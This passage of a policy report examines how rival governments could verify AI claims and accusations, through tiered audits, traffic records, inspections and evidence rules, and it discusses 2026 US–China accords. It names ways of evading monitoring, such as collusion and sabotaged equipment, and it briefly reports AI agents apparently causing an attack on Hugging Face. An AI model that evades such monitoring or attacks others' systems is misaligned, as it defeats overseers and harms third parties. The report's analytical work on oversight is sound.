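| 3, high | Years of full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties, or sabotaged monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
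| 4, very high | Continuous access, several independent teams and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Only the upper two levels address deliberate deception, and neither was feasible when the paper came out. The paper's dates for reaching them depend on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues would not expect a very sceptical party to rely on even a level 3 audit when the stakes are highest. They call level 4 "treaty-grade" and suggest it for checking cooperation between the United States and China. Level 4 auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, offer rewards to whistleblowers and hire people to attack the monitoring system.

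A level 2 audit could still expose several tricks that make a system look stronger than it is. Auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which should reveal whether it reported only its best results. They would also compare the model they examined with the one the company sells. These checks would have settled some arguments about OpenAI's mathematical results more quickly than reading the published proofs.

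Audits would cost little by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. Access is the bigger problem, because auditors at level 3 could examine any system, process or decision, which would give a foreign spy on the team exceptional access too.

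Company audits are also poorly suited to detecting a deception that a government organises. An auditor normally has some power over a company, because customers and investors will notice if the audit goes badly, but a government can order both the company and a domestic audit firm to go along with a lie. Brundage and colleagues accept that level 4 may need auditors from several countries. Those auditors might also need security clearances, and the government under suspicion would presumably have to grant some of them.

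Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true, for example because the company changed the model. Otherwise, a government could pass an audit honestly, replace the system, and keep using the certificate for years.

### Testing boasts and accusations

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are designed to find what a country is hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of them and sorts their measures by whether they stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keep track of new chips, or find hidden ones. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. The paper has no category for a country that claims more than it has, although five proposals would audit declared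 training runs and so catch some exaggerations.

This emphasis makes sense for an agreement that limits AI, because it gives countries a reason to hide work. The same tools have different strengths against a boast or a false accusation:

| Check | Hidden work | Exaggerated claim | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning declared work | Misses anything the country leaves out | Strong, because the claimed result has to appear again | Can support the accused's account of a known site |
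| Traffic records | Can expose undeclared results leaving a known site | Can reveal answers that arrived from elsewhere | Can show what a known site sent at the time in question |
| Power measurements | Can reveal unexplained activity | Weak alone, since heaters can imitate chips | Can show that a site lacked the power for the alleged work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Useful if someone talks | Useful if staff know about the missing chips or hidden helpers | Risky, because a witness may be lying for money or asylum |
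| Searches for hidden sites | Essential | Almost no use | Can find a real site, but cannot prove that none exists |

A boast is the easiest of the three to test. A government that wants others to believe its boast has a strong reason to cooperate, so inspectors can use the procedure in which the government commits to a model and then uses it to solve new problems. If the government refuses, others lose little by ignoring the claim, unless they fear it might be true.

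Accusations are easier to test when they name a place and a time. Suppose a government claims that an attack came from a rival's data centre at 2 p.m. on 12 July. If the traffic device had been running there, the operator could produce the device's data for that hour, and inspectors could compare it with digests that both sides had held since then. A forger could not add an attack to those records afterwards. But the accuser could reply that the rival ran the same model somewhere else.

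An accusation that a secret project exists "somewhere in the country" is almost impossible to disprove. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the same power per chip, a cluster the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3 would need only about 2 MW. Sales records also have gaps. The paper cites an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners and attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the owners. An innocent country therefore cannot account for every chip on its territory, and a forger can always cite the missing chips as evidence of a secret project.

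### Why a confirmed accusation may still be false

When true accusations are rare, even an accurate check can confirm more false accusations than true ones. If 20 of 1,000 accusations are true, a check that catches 95% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones would confirm 19 true accusations and 49 false ones. Only 28% of the confirmed accusations would be true.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

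| Situation | True accusations confirmed | False accusations confirmed | Share of confirmed accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| The check wrongly confirms only 1% of false accusations | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| A second, independent check of the same quality | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Someone adds 1,000 more false accusations | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 100 of the false accusations are forgeries that pass half the time | 19 | 94 | 17% |
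| 500 of the 1,000 accusations are true | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Adding a second check helps more here than improving the first, but only if the two are independent. Two laboratories that examine the same doctored file will probably make the same mistake. Skilled forgeries are the most worrying case in a dispute between governments, because researchers usually measure error rates on honest mistakes, while a forger who knows how the check works will design the evidence to pass it.

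Nobody knows what share of accusations about AI is true. The share could be high as long as only governments with a reputation to protect make accusations, since a failed one would embarrass them. If a confirmed accusation brings sanctions on a rival and a failed one carries no penalty, more governments will make speculative accusations and the share will fall. The rules for making accusations therefore affect how much anyone can trust the check.

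### Rules for evidence from an interested government

A government that accuses a rival often has the best evidence, because its spies were the ones looking. Ignoring that evidence would let real violations go unpunished. Five rules would make it harder to exploit:

1. The accuser explains where the material came from and who handled it. The CIA's three reports about uranium from Niger all turned out to come from one set of forged papers, so tracing them first would have reduced three apparent sources to one. An accuser that cannot name its agent in public could tell a few examiners in private.
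2. The examiners get the original files, since a summary leaves out the details most likely to expose a forgery. For an AI attack, these would include complete network logs and the attacker's whole conversation with the model, because some methods of identifying a model need all of it.
3. At least one important piece of evidence comes from a source that the accuser could not have planted or altered. A foreign chip manufacturer's sales records might qualify, or digests that inspectors already held.
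4. The accused sees enough of the case to answer it, and has a deadline for doing so. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for companies, which would have a formal opportunity to correct auditors' factual errors without controlling the conclusion. If the answer contains secrets, a neutral examiner can read it on the accuser's behalf.
5. If the dispute continues, inspectors visit the place that the accuser named before the accused has had time to empty it.

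Following these rules takes time, which a frightened government may think it doesn't have. In the earlier example, a planted document raised such a government's estimated probability of a secret project from 5% to about 14%, above the 10% at which attacking seemed safer than waiting. If inspectors who would find a real project 60% of the time find nothing, the estimate falls to about 6%, and waiting seems safer again. Even an unreliable inspection could prevent a war if it happened quickly enough.

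A refusal to admit inspectors is evidence too, but its strength depends on why innocent countries refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that uncooperative behaviour counts as a sign of a violation in nuclear non-proliferation, and suggests that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Suppose a guilty country would refuse 80% of the time, and an innocent one 40% of the time to protect its trade and military secrets. A refusal would then be only twice as likely from a guilty country, and would raise the 28% chance in the original example to 44%.

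If inspectors agreed to look only at certain rooms and instruments, an innocent country might refuse just 10% of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of guilt from 28% to 76%. Protecting the accused country's secrets this way makes refusal stronger evidence. It also makes false accusations less useful for spying. Without such limits, a country could accuse a rival of an invented secret project to get its experts inside the rival's best laboratory.

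### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accuser the direct right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Under Article IX, the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The accused state can protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering sensitive equipment, but it must then try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

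The same article protects members against false accusations. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Afterwards, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and it may make an abusive accuser pay some of the costs. These provisions make a false accusation riskier for the accuser, as the false-alarm example suggests they should. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would cope with a skilful forgery. The lack of requests may mean that governments prefer to settle suspicions privately, or fear that an inspection will find nothing.

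The IAEA decides for itself whether to ask for a special nuclear inspection, and it can combine other governments' intelligence with its own measurements. In 1993, it asked to visit two suspected waste sites in North Korea because its laboratory results did not match the country's declaration about plutonium and American satellite images pointed to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's own samples gave it good reason to press its case, even though the images came from a government hostile to North Korea.

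The IAEA has also struggled to give an accused country a fair chance to reply. Several governments gave it documents that appeared to describe Iranian research on nuclear weapons, and Iran called the documents forgeries. The agency reported in May 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran could therefore complain that it had to answer documents it could not examine. The agency later judged the information credible overall, after comparing material from more than ten countries with its own findings.

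An AI agreement could borrow from both the IAEA and the chemical weapons treaty. IAEA inspectors build up their own records over years, which they can compare with an accuser's story. The chemical weapons treaty is better at holding accusers responsible for what they say. AI inspectors would still lack nuclear inspectors' most useful evidence, the particles plutonium leaves behind that a laboratory can identify long afterwards. A company can delete a model without physically changing the building.

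### Pledges, auditors and a hotline in 2026

AI companies have begun to accept more outside scrutiny, though mainly to show that their systems are safe. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could notice changes that a visiting auditor would miss, but a rival government would still want to know who chose them and what they were allowed to see.

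On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor examines both, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties, and puts no federal agency in charge. It does not name the auditors or specify their tests.

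The White House and the companies added some dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first review by a board committee by the same day. A government group called the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at around that time, since Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it had 120 days from early October. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".)

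These audits may help American officials learn what American companies can do. They offer a foreign rival little protection against deception, because the signatories are all American and a company that misleads its auditor breaks no rule in the accord. In the earlier model's terms, the penalty for lying is mostly damage to the company's reputation.

After a summit in September, the United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one says "AI". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

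In a speech in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He said a direct communication channel between the two countries on AI was still being prepared. Each country would use it to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which draws on the official text.

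Such a channel could be valuable when an AI attack has no human attacker. OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents as the likely source of the July attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, an early message from Washington might have stopped Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, and the channel Bessent described includes no inspection to verify the message.

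The American government may not know what to report. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides them among several ministries and agencies, and it has no equivalent specialised testing body.

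Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise would be very hard for outsiders to check, because an order that a human approved can look exactly like one that a machine issued. He also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Even if that is true, the models' origin does not identify the attackers.

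### How soon rivals could have reliable checks

Optimists think the technology could be ready within a few years of serious investment. Brundage and colleagues give the most specific dates, and they suggest that audits able to detect deliberate deception might arrive in late 2027. Their dates already look ambitious. They expected the second of their four levels of audit to be practical by mid-2026, yet in December the companies that signed the White House accord were still arranging to hire auditors. That delay is better evidence of the companies' priorities than of whether the audits would work, but the two upper levels need money and cooperation.

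The traffic device could probably be ready for a first demonstration sooner than that, given its modest cost. After a demonstration with one server, hostile experts would still need to attack a full-sized installation until they can no longer find a way through, which is the hardest part.

Sceptics worry more about politics. Lee and Hedlin expect the United States and China to take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. The Shenzhen summit produced a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips only days before the summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think those restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain the relationship further.

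The two governments also disagree about whether restraint is too risky. In a 2025 interview that Cankaya and colleagues quote, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Reliable verification would partly address that concern. But governments are unlikely to let inspectors into their data centres until they want an agreement, and they may not want one until they believe inspections would work.

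The two governments could adopt rules for accusations before inspections of data centres, because the rules need no new hardware. They could agree to send original files through the incident channel and to wait a fixed number of days for a reply before retaliating. A challenge inspection would be much harder to accept, because both countries keep their most advanced military work secret and each would expect the other to use the visit to learn as much as it could.
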